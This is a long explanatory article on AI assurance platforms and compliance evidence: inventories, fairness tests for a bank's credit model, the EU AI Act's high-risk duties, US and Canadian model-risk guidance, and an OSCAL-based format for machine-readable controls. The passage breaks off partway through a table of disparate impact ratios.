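# AI assurance platforms: how they produce evidence for audits and regulators

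## What an AI assurance platform is

An AI assurance platform is software that documents, tests and monitors AI systems and keeps the results as evidence for managers, customers, auditors and regulators. For example, a bank might use a machine-learning model to score loan applicants. Its managers want to know whether the scores predict who will repay and whether the model treats men and women alike, and its regulator may ask the same. Without a platform, the answers tend to be scattered across a data scientist's notebook, emails and a slide deck. The platform lists the model in an inventory, tests it, stores each result with the data and model version used, sends the records to the people who have to sign them, and produces a report.

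People still decide which groups of applicants to compare, how large a gap to tolerate, which data to test on, and whether to use a model that passes. They also decide how much of this to do. US bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they will if weak risk management is combined with unsafe practices or a breach of law. Banks therefore have a good deal of freedom to decide what evidence to gather.

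### Assurance, evidence, control and audit

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance, a term borrowed from accountancy, as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. For a bank's credit model, measuring means running the model on past applicants and counting its errors. Evaluating means comparing the error rate with a limit, and communicating means reporting the result to a credit committee or a supervisor in a form they can use.

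Evidence is a record that bears on a claim about the system, such as a test result, a log, a document or an approval. A control is a stated measure or check meant to keep a named risk within a set limit. For example, "The approval rate for women must be at least 80% of the rate for men, and we check this every month" is a control, and each monthly result is evidence of whether it works. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for company AI governance software, notes that a control that leaves no evidence is hard to defend.

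An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of the work. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, says that auditors need fixed requirements before they can know what information to collect. Auditors also check more than whether a record exists. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) counts incident reports as evidence, and the matching audit test is to check that the incidents led to a suitable response, such as a change to the model or a stronger control.

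### Who examines, and who may certify

How far an outsider can rely on an examination depends partly on who did it. ISO/IEC sorts assessment work by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed:

- **First party:** the organisation that provides the system assesses it. The bank's own developers and internal auditors fall here.
- **Second party:** someone with a user's interest does the work, such as a customer checking a supplier. Regulators who protect consumers also belong here in ISO/IEC's scheme, which may surprise readers who think of a regulator as a neutral outsider.
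- **Third party:** a body independent of the provider, with no user interest in the system, does the work.

Whether work is first-party depends on who controls it. A consultant who performs internal audits under the bank's direction is still doing first-party work. Similarly, the bank's test results from an outside vendor's platform are not third-party evidence, because the bank still picks the data and sets the limits.

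First-party audits can still be worth having. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems or build auditing tools. Ojewale and colleagues count internal auditors who work apart from the product and engineering teams as independent, and note that such auditors get better access than outsiders. They also warn that internal audits can give false comfort, which critics call "audit washing".

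*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes how an examination leads to a conclusion. Testing, inspection or audit produces reports, and someone decides whether those reports demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. If they do, someone issues a statement of conformity, and repeat checks (surveillance) keep it valid. The statement is called a declaration if the provider issues it and a certification if a third party does. A manufacturer may test its own product and declare that it conforms, but only a third party may certify it, according to the matrix in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*.

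A certificate can cover a product, a process or management system, or a person, and it helps buyers to check which. Certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, covers how a bank organises its AI work, so a certified bank could still run a poor credit model. A certificate for the bank's model validator covers only the validator's skills.

Accreditation is one level above certification. An authoritative body confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service assesses the certifier, which in turn assesses the bank. A green "compliant" badge on a platform's dashboard is neither certification nor accreditation, and can at most support the bank's own declaration.

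### The working parts

Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026), in *PASTA*, analysed ten commercial platforms and found that they converge on a common set of components: an inventory of AI systems, risk assessment, automated model tests and compliance questionnaires. ValidMind, a vendor whose product centres on model risk in banks, also describes workflows, monitoring and exports, the parts that turn scattered results into a file. Put together, a full platform looks roughly like this:

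| Part | What it does | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Lists each AI system with its owner, purpose, data sources, risk tier and status | An entry for the credit-scoring model and its owner |
| Control library | Holds the checks and links them to laws, standards or company policy | "Women's approval rate at least 80% of men's" |
| Test runner | Runs the checks on the model and its data | Calculates the ratio on past applications |
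| Monitoring connection | Brings in data from the live system and raises alerts | Recalculates the ratio each month |
| Evidence store | Keeps results with their date, model version and inputs | The ratio, and the dataset behind it |
| Approval workflow | Sends the file to named people and records their decisions | Sign-off by a validator and an approver |
| Report export | Gathers the records into a document or bundle | A PDF for the credit committee |

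Every later step depends on the inventory, because unregistered systems don't get tested. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) calls these systems "shadow AI". A developer can connect a product to an outside model with a single request to the model's provider, long before a review committee meets.

A ValidMind sample notebook for a credit scorecard shows how the test runner feeds the store. The developer registers the model and picks a template called "Credit Risk Scorecard", which sets the document's structure and the tests to run. A snippet of code then links the notebook to the model's record. Each dataset gets an identifier so that a later reader can see which data a test used. Many of the tests are simple, such as checking whether one outcome makes up less than 10% of the data or whether more than 1% of values are missing. The notebook runs each test and then logs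 the result with a separate command, so the developer can leave a disappointing result out of the record.

### One result, from test to report

IBM's *AI governance tutorial* follows a mortgage-approval model at a fictional "Golden Bank" through most of these parts. The fairness score is the piece of evidence to watch.

It begins with the model itself. As the data scientist builds it, the software captures metadata about it automatically in what IBM calls a factsheet, a running record of the model's history. A second notebook then sets up the checks. The fairness check names women as the group to watch and sets a floor of 80%, using a measure called disparate impact:

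disparate impact = share of women approved ÷ share of men approved

If the model approved 60% of men and 54% of women, it would score 90% and pass, but if it approved only 45% of women, it would score 75% and fail.

Next, the data scientist uploads a file of labelled applications held back from training, and the platform computes the score. Golden Bank's score is above 100%, so women fare slightly better than men on this measure. The same run checks accuracy using the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen qualified applicant above a randomly chosen unqualified one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The minimum is 0.7, and the model scores at least 0.9.

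A validator opens the "fieldwork", selects "Passed Review", adds a comment and closes the validation. A reviewer confirms that validation is complete, and an approver changes the model's status to "Approved for Deployment". Finally, someone exports the whole record as a PDF, web page or Word file.

The chain is complete, but some steps involve little checking. In its tutorial, IBM supplies the validator's comment for the reader to type in, makes uploading the validator's report optional, and advises that the fairness figures need no further review because the model passed. This is forgivable in a tutorial, but a real bank that worked the same way would have several signatures based on very little examination.

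The tutorial also concludes that the model treats all applicants fairly, but its test compared only men and women. Age and ethnicity would each need a separate test. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate this kind of incomplete coverage with an electrical safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but not the heating element. ValidMind's credit example requires more of the validator, who checks the developer's data-quality steps, reproduces the results independently and compares the model with a rival, or "challenger", model.

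### Types of product

Few products do all of this equally well, and the label "AI assurance" covers many kinds of software and services. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British AI assurance market had more than 524 companies and a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. The most useful way to sort the products is by what they produce.

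Governance and workflow products, such as Credo AI and OneTrust, produce completed assessments, approvals and reports. Yang and colleagues found that these products approach compliance in two ways. Credo AI, VerifyWise and others use questionnaires, with a separate form for each regulation. OneTrust and others build automated checks into technical workflows, which works only once there is a system to scan. Questionnaires can be used earlier, but the evidence they produce consists of people's answers. Published prices ranged from $799 a month for VerifyWise to $170,000 a year for Collibra.

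Testing tools produce scores. LangSmith and Arize's Phoenix, for example, grade the output of language models for faults such as invented facts, sometimes using another model as the judge. Monitoring tools such as Datadog and New Relic produce logs, measurements and traces (step-by-step records of how a system handled a request). In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) argue that monitoring only describes what a system did, while governance also has to enforce rules on it. They have a commercial interest in this argument because they are describing their own company's governance platform, but the distinction is fair. The line between testing and monitoring is less clear. Bandara and colleagues, for example, list both LangSmith and Arize as monitoring products.

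Open-source development kits, such as Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, give developers functions to call from their own code. These functions return a number or a chart, and it is up to the developer to save it. A kit can also be used within a larger product. For example, the ValidMind credit notebook installs Fairlearn.

Government-backed toolkits produce tests or results under a public body's name. NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test is one, and Singapore's AI Verify is another.

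Ojewale and colleagues collected 390 audit tools up to September 2023, most of them free and open-source. Nearly half helped auditors set or manage standards, and about three in ten measured performance. Only two were for communicating the results of an audit. A commercial platform's export function fills some of that gap, but it serves the company that pays for the platform. Journalists and other outside auditors often had to build their own tools just to get data.

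### From security settings to model behaviour

Much of this design comes from security compliance. To pass a SOC 2 audit (a common American check on how a firm protects customers' data) or obtain ISO 27001 certification for information security, software companies used to gather evidence by hand. Staff took screenshots of cloud consoles and compiled them for the auditor. Bandara and colleagues estimate that this typically took more than a hundred person-hours per audit cycle, and a screenshot could be out of date by the time the auditor saw it.

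Vanta, Drata and Secureframe automated the job with software that connects to services such as Amazon's cloud, GitHub and the login provider Okta, reads the configuration settings on a schedule and matches them to a list of controls. This works well because checking a typical security control means looking up a plain fact that is already stored somewhere, such as whether every employee account requires a second login step.

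The bank can't answer its question by checking a setting, because nothing in a credit model's configuration records whether it approves women and men at similar rates. Somebody has to run the model on suitable data and measure what it does, then repeat the test when the model or the applicants change. Configuration checks are still useful for AI, for example to confirm who can alter the model or whether logging is on. But a platform that only checks configuration has no evidence about the model's decisions. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Vanta covers more than 35 compliance frameworks but lists no model testing.

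Bandara and colleagues make this criticism of the older products to promote their own framework, which answers only part of it. The framework searches monitoring data for unregistered AI systems, which improves on waiting for developers to fill in a form. For privacy reasons, though, its probes read configuration metadata but not source code or the content of prompts. They can confirm that a fairness test is in place, but the bank still has to design and run the test.

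## Find out what evidence the rules require

A platform can store any number of records about a credit model, so a bank has to know which ones the law requires. It should start with how the system is used, because the EU AI Act imposes heavy duties on an algorithm that scores loan applicants but almost none on the same algorithm when it recommends films. The bank then has to determine whether it counts as the system's builder or only its user, because builders owe more evidence.

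The European Union amended the AI Act in July 2026, so many older summaries are wrong. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current wording.

### Decide whether the system is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of what people use it for. The product rule covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, but only if EU product law requires a third party to assess that product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The use rule covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam scoring, remote biometric identification and credit scoring.

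The 2026 amendments narrowed the product rule. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Industrial machinery is now covered separately, through AI requirements that the Commission will write into machinery law.

A system with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that checks whether a loan application has all its pages might qualify. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their finances or reliability. Credit scoring does this, so the bank's model is high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

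A provider that relies on the exemption to classify its system as not high-risk must still write down its reasoning before launch, register the system, and give the reasoning to authorities on request. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give practical examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. They came out in May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for final guidelines.

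### What a provider must be able to show

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for a high-risk system, and Article 17 sets requirements for the company that provides it. Other articles add duties once the system is in use.

| Duty | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Register of known and foreseeable risks, measures against them, test results, and the decision to accept the remaining risk | Provider |
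| Data governance (10) | Origin and preparation of the data, checks for bias, known gaps | Provider |
| Technical documentation (11) | A file with the contents of Annex IV | Provider, for 10 years |
| Logs (12, 19, 26(6)) | Automatic record of events | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls, for at least six months |
| Information for deployers (13) | Instructions for use, with accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks | Provider writes them, deployer keeps a copy |
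| Human oversight (14, 26(2)) | Controls for understanding, overriding and stopping the system; names and training of the overseers | Provider for the controls, deployer for the people |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15) | Results of performance, fault and attack tests | Provider |
| Quality management (17) | Written policies, procedures and responsibilities | Provider, for 10 years |
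| Post-market monitoring (72) | A plan, and the data collected under it | Provider, partly from deployers |
| Serious incidents (73) | Reports to the authority | Provider, after notice from the deployer where needed |

Article 9 requires a provider to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it must choose its measures and limits before it runs the test. Suppose women's approval rate comes out at 78% of men's and someone then lowers the floor from 80% to 75%. The model now passes, but the result does not satisfy Article 9. An examiner can spot the problem only if the record shows when the bank approved each limit, so the platform should store that information with the results. The Act sets no number, so the bank chooses the 80% floor itself and must be able to explain why it suits a lending model.

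Article 10 makes some fairness tests harder to document than others. The bank can compare men and women using ordinary personal data, but comparing ethnic groups requires data that EU privacy law specially protects. The bank may use that data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and record why it was needed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission from providers of high-risk systems to their deployers and to other AI systems, under the same safeguards.

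Annex IV sets the contents of the technical documentation:

- a general description of the system and its intended purpose
- a detailed account of how the provider built it, including design choices, data, oversight measures, tests and cybersecurity
- how the system works in use, what it can and can't do, and how people control it
- why the performance metrics are suitable
- the risk management system
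- changes over the system's life
- the standards applied, or the other solutions used instead
- a copy of the EU declaration of conformity
- the post-market monitoring plan

Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to draw up and notified bodies have to accept.

The rules on logs are looser. Article 12 sets minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. A credit model's provider decides what to log, as long as the logs help people to spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system. A provider must keep the technical file for ten years, but six months can be enough for logs, so the record of a decision could be gone when a rejected applicant complains a year later. Banks have to keep their logs with the records that financial-services law requires,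 which may mean keeping them for longer.

To monitor a system, the provider must collect and analyse data throughout its life and check that it still complies. According to the European Union's *Article 72*, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The first high-risk duties start three months later, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to set up its data collection.

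A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. For a credit model, the most likely of these is unlawful discrimination. According to Openlayer, a vendor of monitoring software, the provider must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the impact is widespread. The platform should therefore record when somebody first noticed the problem and when the bank confirmed it.

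### Conformity assessment

Before launch, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the legal requirements. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider does this itself. Under Annex VI, it checks its quality management system against Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and confirms that development and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system.

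Credit scoring follows this route, so the Act lets a bank launch its model without outside examination. The bank's declaration is first-party work in ISO/IEC's terms. An authority might look at the file only after something has gone wrong. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools.

Biometric systems face a stricter rule. Their provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute, common specifications. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, a notified body must assess the quality management system and the technical documentation. The body's certificate lasts at most four years, and extending it requires a reassessment.

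For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which must also cover the AI requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. It can do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A standard that covers only data quality gives no presumption about human oversight. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. Providers can comply without a harmonised standard, but they have to explain and defend their own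 methods.

Under Article 42, a system's data are presumed to suit the setting where people will use it if the provider trained and tested the system on data from that setting. This presumption doesn't depend on following a standard. It gives the bank a good reason to record which countries and types of customer its past applications came from.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A bank that expects to retrain its model each year should therefore describe the retraining, and the limits on it, in the file for the original assessment.

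### Dates and costs

The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles on monitoring and incidents apply only to high-risk systems, so in practice they should start on the same dates.

Many pages still give August 2026, including the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Openlayer's page gives April 2026, which was wrong even under the original Act. A platform that loads its deadlines from a vendor's template could easily contain the same mistake.

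If the bank puts its credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption for older systems gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, which may not be good for applicants.

Cost estimates need as much care as dates. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a figure of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission but doesn't name a document. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives no figure per system, but estimates the total cost of compliance at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification. For a credit model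 that costs €200,000 to develop, that would be up to €8,000–€10,000 for compliance and another €4,000–€10,000 for verification.

These sums leave out the quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defended the omission by arguing that most companies making AI systems already have one. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's cost study, estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The low figures are plausible for a bank, because the Act accepts its existing governance under financial law in place of most of Article 17. A start-up selling its first scoring model could face a bill many times higher. All these estimates predate the final Act, so they are a rough guide at best.

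### How three other regimes compare

**US bank guidance.** The Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* with letter SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The guidance replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance that many bank templates still cite, and SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering. The OCC announced the same guidance for national banks in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

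Under the guidance, a bank normally validates a model before first use by examining its design and assumptions and comparing its outputs with actual outcomes. For a credit model, that comparison means checking whether the applicants it rated as safe repaid their loans. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed. These principles also cover models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code.

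The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A model that predicts repayment well but treats a group of applicants unfairly could therefore pass the guidance's main tests, and US fair-lending law covers that unfairness separately. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies plan to ask for information on both, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), but for now banks must decide for themselves what evidence to keep for these systems.

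**Canada.** *Guideline E-23*, from the federal financial regulator OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers banks, insurers and trust companies. It is also based on principles, but the minimum records it requires are specific enough to become fields in a platform. Every model must have an ID, a name and description, a risk rating, an owner, a developer and an origin on record. A model with more than negligible risk must have 11 further entries, including its version, data sources, approved uses, limitations, reviewer, approver and next review date.

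Someone independent of the developers must review these models on a schedule and after events such as a change of data or a breach of a performance limit. An approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if there are compensating safeguards or a justification. The guideline applies to AI and machine learning generally, without the US exception for generative systems. OSFI expects institutions to consider biased outcomes as well as financial loss.

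**General-purpose models in the EU.** The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is for companies that provide models with many possible uses, such as those behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. They fill in a standard documentation form about the model and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models also write a safety framework, give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, and report serious incidents.

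This evidence concerns the model before anyone has put it to a particular use. A bank that builds a loan adviser on such a model can use the documentation, but it contains nothing about the bank's own applicants. Signing the code also does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would. Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission has had to publish its assessment of whether such codes are adequate.

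### The bank's finished list

Suppose a bank in the EU builds its own credit model and starts using it in 2028. It is the provider, because it puts the system into service under its own name, and it is also the deployer. Its list might look like this:

| When | Record | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Classification note: scores people's credit, profiles them, no exemption | Legal team |
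| At the start | Risk register, covering wrongful refusals, unequal approval rates and foreseeable misuse | Model owner |
| Before testing | Limits and the reasons for them, such as a women-to-men approval ratio of at least 80%, with the approval date | Credit committee |
| Before testing | Data record: source of past applications, cleaning steps, groups with too few cases | Developers |
| Before launch | Results for accuracy, fairness, faults and attacks, with model and data versions | Developers and validator |
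| Before launch | Instructions for loan officers, including known weak spots | Developers |
| Before launch | Names, authority and training of the people who can override the score | Lending department |
| Before launch | Procedures for risk management, monitoring and incidents, alongside the bank's existing governance | Compliance team |
| Before launch | Fundamental rights impact assessment, and notice of its results to the authority | Lending and legal teams |
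| Before launch | Annex IV file, self-assessment, signed declaration and registration | Model owner |
| In use | Notices telling applicants that the bank uses the system | Lending department |
| In use | Logs of scores and overrides | IT department |
| In use | Monitoring results, compared with the original limits | Model owner |
| After a problem | Time of discovery, investigation, report and correction | Compliance team |

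The fundamental rights impact assessment is easy to miss because it falls on deployers, and most private deployers don't need one. Article 27 does require one for credit scoring. The bank must describe who its use of the model could harm, how people will oversee the model, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how applicants can complain. It can refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap.

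The bank could also use many of these records in the US or Canada. For Canada, it would need to add a risk rating, a named approver and a date for the next review. It would also need an independent review, which the EU list doesn't include. The bank chose to have the validator shown in the table, and that choice is normal more because of banking supervisors than because of the AI Act.

### Common errors

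Many classification errors come from focusing on features that don't affect the classification. If a bank's model profiles applicants to judge their creditworthiness, using simple statistics or having a person sign each decision does not make it low-risk. Classifying a system too strictly is also a mistake, and it wastes money. Annex III excludes fraud detection from its credit-scoring entry, so a tool that only looks for forged payslips should not need all the evidence required for the credit model.

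Vendors sometimes try to avoid the high-risk category through careful wording in the technical file. This won't work if their marketing contradicts the file, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by its sales materials. A vendor that advertises instant credit checks in a brochure can't credibly describe the product to a regulator as a general analytics tool. The classification note should therefore include the brochure.

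A more serious error is to become a provider without noticing. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a bank could buy a credit model with complete documentation and retrain it with new variables that the vendor's assessment did not cover. The vendor's test results would then be for a model the bank no longer uses, and if the retraining affects compliance, the bank needs its own assessment.

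A bank may also become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the software. If staff start using a general chatbot to judge loan applicants, they have changed the chatbot's purpose. The original provider would then normally have to supply documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the bank would still have to produce all the required evidence for a system it did not build, and would have to negotiate with the supplier for information.

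## Turn a requirement into a check that software can run

The bank now has a list of the records it needs, including fairness results and the limits to judge them by. The legal duties behind the list are written in prose. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to examine their data for possible biases, and software can't check that until somebody decides what to measure. A mistake in that decision can be hard to spot later, because the software will run a wrong check as reliably as a right one.

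### From legal clause to stored result

For the bank's credit model, the work might go like this:

1. Clause: the compliance team picks out the duty to look for bias in Article 10, and notes which version of the Act it read.
2. Risk: the model owner writes down what could go wrong, such as "the model approves women much less often than men".
3. Control: the bank states a rule, "women's approval rate must be at least 80% of men's".
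4. Metric: a developer chooses the function that calculates the ratio and the data to run it on.
5. Threshold: the credit committee approves 0.80 and records its reasons.
6. Action on failure: the bank decides whether a result below 0.80 blocks the model's release, sends a warning or only goes into a log.
7. Stored result: the software saves the ratio, the number of people in each group, the limit, the outcome, the time, and the data and model versions.

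The metric has to match the risk. Suppose the bank worries more about refusing women who would have repaid. It tests the model on 100 men and 100 women, and 50 people in each group are creditworthy. The model approves 50 men, of whom 45 are creditworthy, and 45 women, of whom only 25 are. The approval ratio is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.90, which passes comfortably. But the model has approved 90% of the creditworthy men and only 50% of the creditworthy women. To detect that gap, the bank would need to compare approval rates among creditworthy applicants.

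### A common format for controls and results

Most platforms store these steps in their own format, which makes it awkward to move evidence between them. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes using OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language. NIST developed OSCAL for cybersecurity, and FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for the US government, requires it. The lead author founded Venturalítica, which makes the tool in the paper, and declares that interest. The tool is open source, so others can check it.

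The paper describes six types of OSCAL document, confusingly called models:

| OSCAL model | What it holds | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | All the bank's checks on AI systems |
| Profile | The controls chosen for one context | Those for credit scoring under the AI Act |
| Component definition | How a system or tool carries out the controls | The function that calculates the ratio |
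| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | Approval ratio, before launch, floor of 0.80 |
| Assessment results | Values, times, passes and failures | 0.90, pass |
| Plan of action and milestones | Work to fix failed controls | "Retrain the model and test it again" |

Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide* lists another OSCAL type, the system security plan, which the paper leaves out.

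A control in OSCAL has an ID, a description and a list of properties. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues add 16 properties for AI:

- The test itself needs a metric, a comparison operator, a threshold and a target (the system, model or dataset).
- Its timing and method depend on the lifecycle phase, the evaluation window (once per run, say, or over a sliding period) and whether software, a person or both do the evaluation.
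- Severity and enforcement mode determine how seriously to treat a failure and what happens next.
- Four IDs link the control to a risk, a treatment for that risk, a company objective and a company policy.
- The last three record the reason for the threshold, the criteria for accepting the remaining risk, and any consultation with the people affected.

The links let a reader trace a failed check back to the reason for it. If the gender ratio is 0.65 and the minimum is 0.80, the reader can follow the record to the planned treatment (reweighting the training data), then to the risk of gender discrimination in lending, and then to the objective and policy that led the bank to address that risk. One control entry can apply to both training and live monitoring.

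Software ignores any property it doesn't recognise. This keeps older OSCAL tools working, but a tool that ignores the enforcement mode could let a failed model through even if the file is valid.

The design has three layers. In the policy layer, a compliance officer writes the controls in a text file, which developers keep under version control with the model's code. The evidence layer wraps the training script and starts seven probes. They record:

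- which functions the code calls
- hashes of the data and model files, which reveal later changes
- a bill of materials for the software
- the computing environment
- hardware use
- estimated carbon emissions
- whether the enforcement checks ran

The enforcement layer reads each control, runs the matching function from a library of 104 and compares the result with the threshold. It writes an "observation" for each evaluation and a "finding" for each control. If a control fails, the layer also opens a risk entry and a task to fix the failure. Then, depending on the enforcement mode, it logs the failure, sends a warning or stops the run.

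The probes mostly record the circumstances of a test, such as how much memory the computer used. These records help someone who wants to repeat the test, but evidence about whether women got loans has to come from the controls.

### The credit test and the medical test

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried the system on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loans from the 1970s, of which 700 were good and 300 bad. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to tell the two apart, and applied five controls:

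| Stage | Control | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class imbalance | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender disparate impact | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age disparate impact | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender parity difference | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

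The parity difference is the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be good risks, so 0.012 means 1.2 percentage points. The paper reports this result after reweighting, a method that makes some training records count for more than others. Each record's weight is

w = P(g) × P(y) ÷ P(g, y)

where g is the borrower's group and y is the outcome. The borrowers coded as women make up 31% of the dataset, and 70% of all loans are good. If sex and repayment were unrelated, 0.31 × 0.70 = 21.7% of the records would be women with good loans. The actual share is 20.1%, so each of those records gets a weight of 21.7 ÷ 20.1 = 1.08. Women with bad loans get 0.85. With the weights applied, both groups have the same share of good loans. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't give the parity difference before reweighting, though, so their result doesn't show how much the method helped.

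The two checks on the trained model are also weak. A model that approved everyone would pass both, because it would classify 700 of the 1,000 loans correctly, an accuracy of 0.70, and would have no gender gap. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) includes a cost table that makes accepting a bad borrower five times as costly as refusing a good one. On that scale, approving everyone would cost 1,500 points and refusing everyone only 700. A bank would do better to set a maximum cost than a minimum accuracy.

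The age check failed, and in blocking mode it would have stopped the training. In the paper, the run continued, and age remained for a later round of work because the reweighting dealt only with gender. But the 0.286 may not show much about older or younger borrowers in general. Venturalitica's *Level 1* tutorial, which gets the same figure, describes the control as a ratio for "raw age" and connects it to the column of ages in years. If the software treats every year of age as its own group, a few people can determine the result. For example, if two of seven borrowers of one age repaid and all borrowers of another age did, the ratio would be 0.286. The bank should define age bands before it runs this check.

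The second test used a ready-made model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. Its controls covered overlap with the correct outline (the Dice coefficient), sensitivity and specificity, broken down by patients' age and gender. The same software produced 37 rows of results, so the format can handle a very different kind of model, but the paper doesn't report the scores. The paper also places the system under Annex III of the AI Act, whereas AI in medical devices normally becomes high-risk through product law, so the controls may be linked to the wrong clause.

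### Work the gender ratio by hand

The ratio of women's to men's approval rates is one case of the disparate impact ratio:

disparate impact ratio = favourable rate of the protected group ÷ favourable rate of the reference group

The outcomes can be a model's decisions or the labels already in a dataset. AIF360, the Python package of IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, can calculate the ratio from either. The gender check before training uses the labels. In German Credit, these describe repayment and can't show who was refused a loan, because everyone in the dataset received one. Venturalitica's tutorial nevertheless describes the bad loans as "rejected".

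The paper reports two conflicting results for this check. Its results table lists 0.818, which passes at a threshold of 0.80. Its text reports a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which fails.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) provides the counts needed to sort this out. Of 310 borrowers coded as women, 109 defaulted, and of 690 coded as men, 191 did. Since 109 ÷ 310 = 35.16% and 191 ÷ 690 = 27.68%, the paper's "positive" rates are rates of bad credit. The favourable outcome is good credit:

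- women: 201 ÷ 310 = 64.84%
- men: 499 ÷ 690 = 72.32%
- ratio: 64.84 ÷ 72.32 = 0.897

On the paper's coding, then, the data pass. The same counts can produce four different ratios, depending on which outcome counts as favourable and which group goes on top:

| Outcome counted | Division | Ratio | At a floor of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
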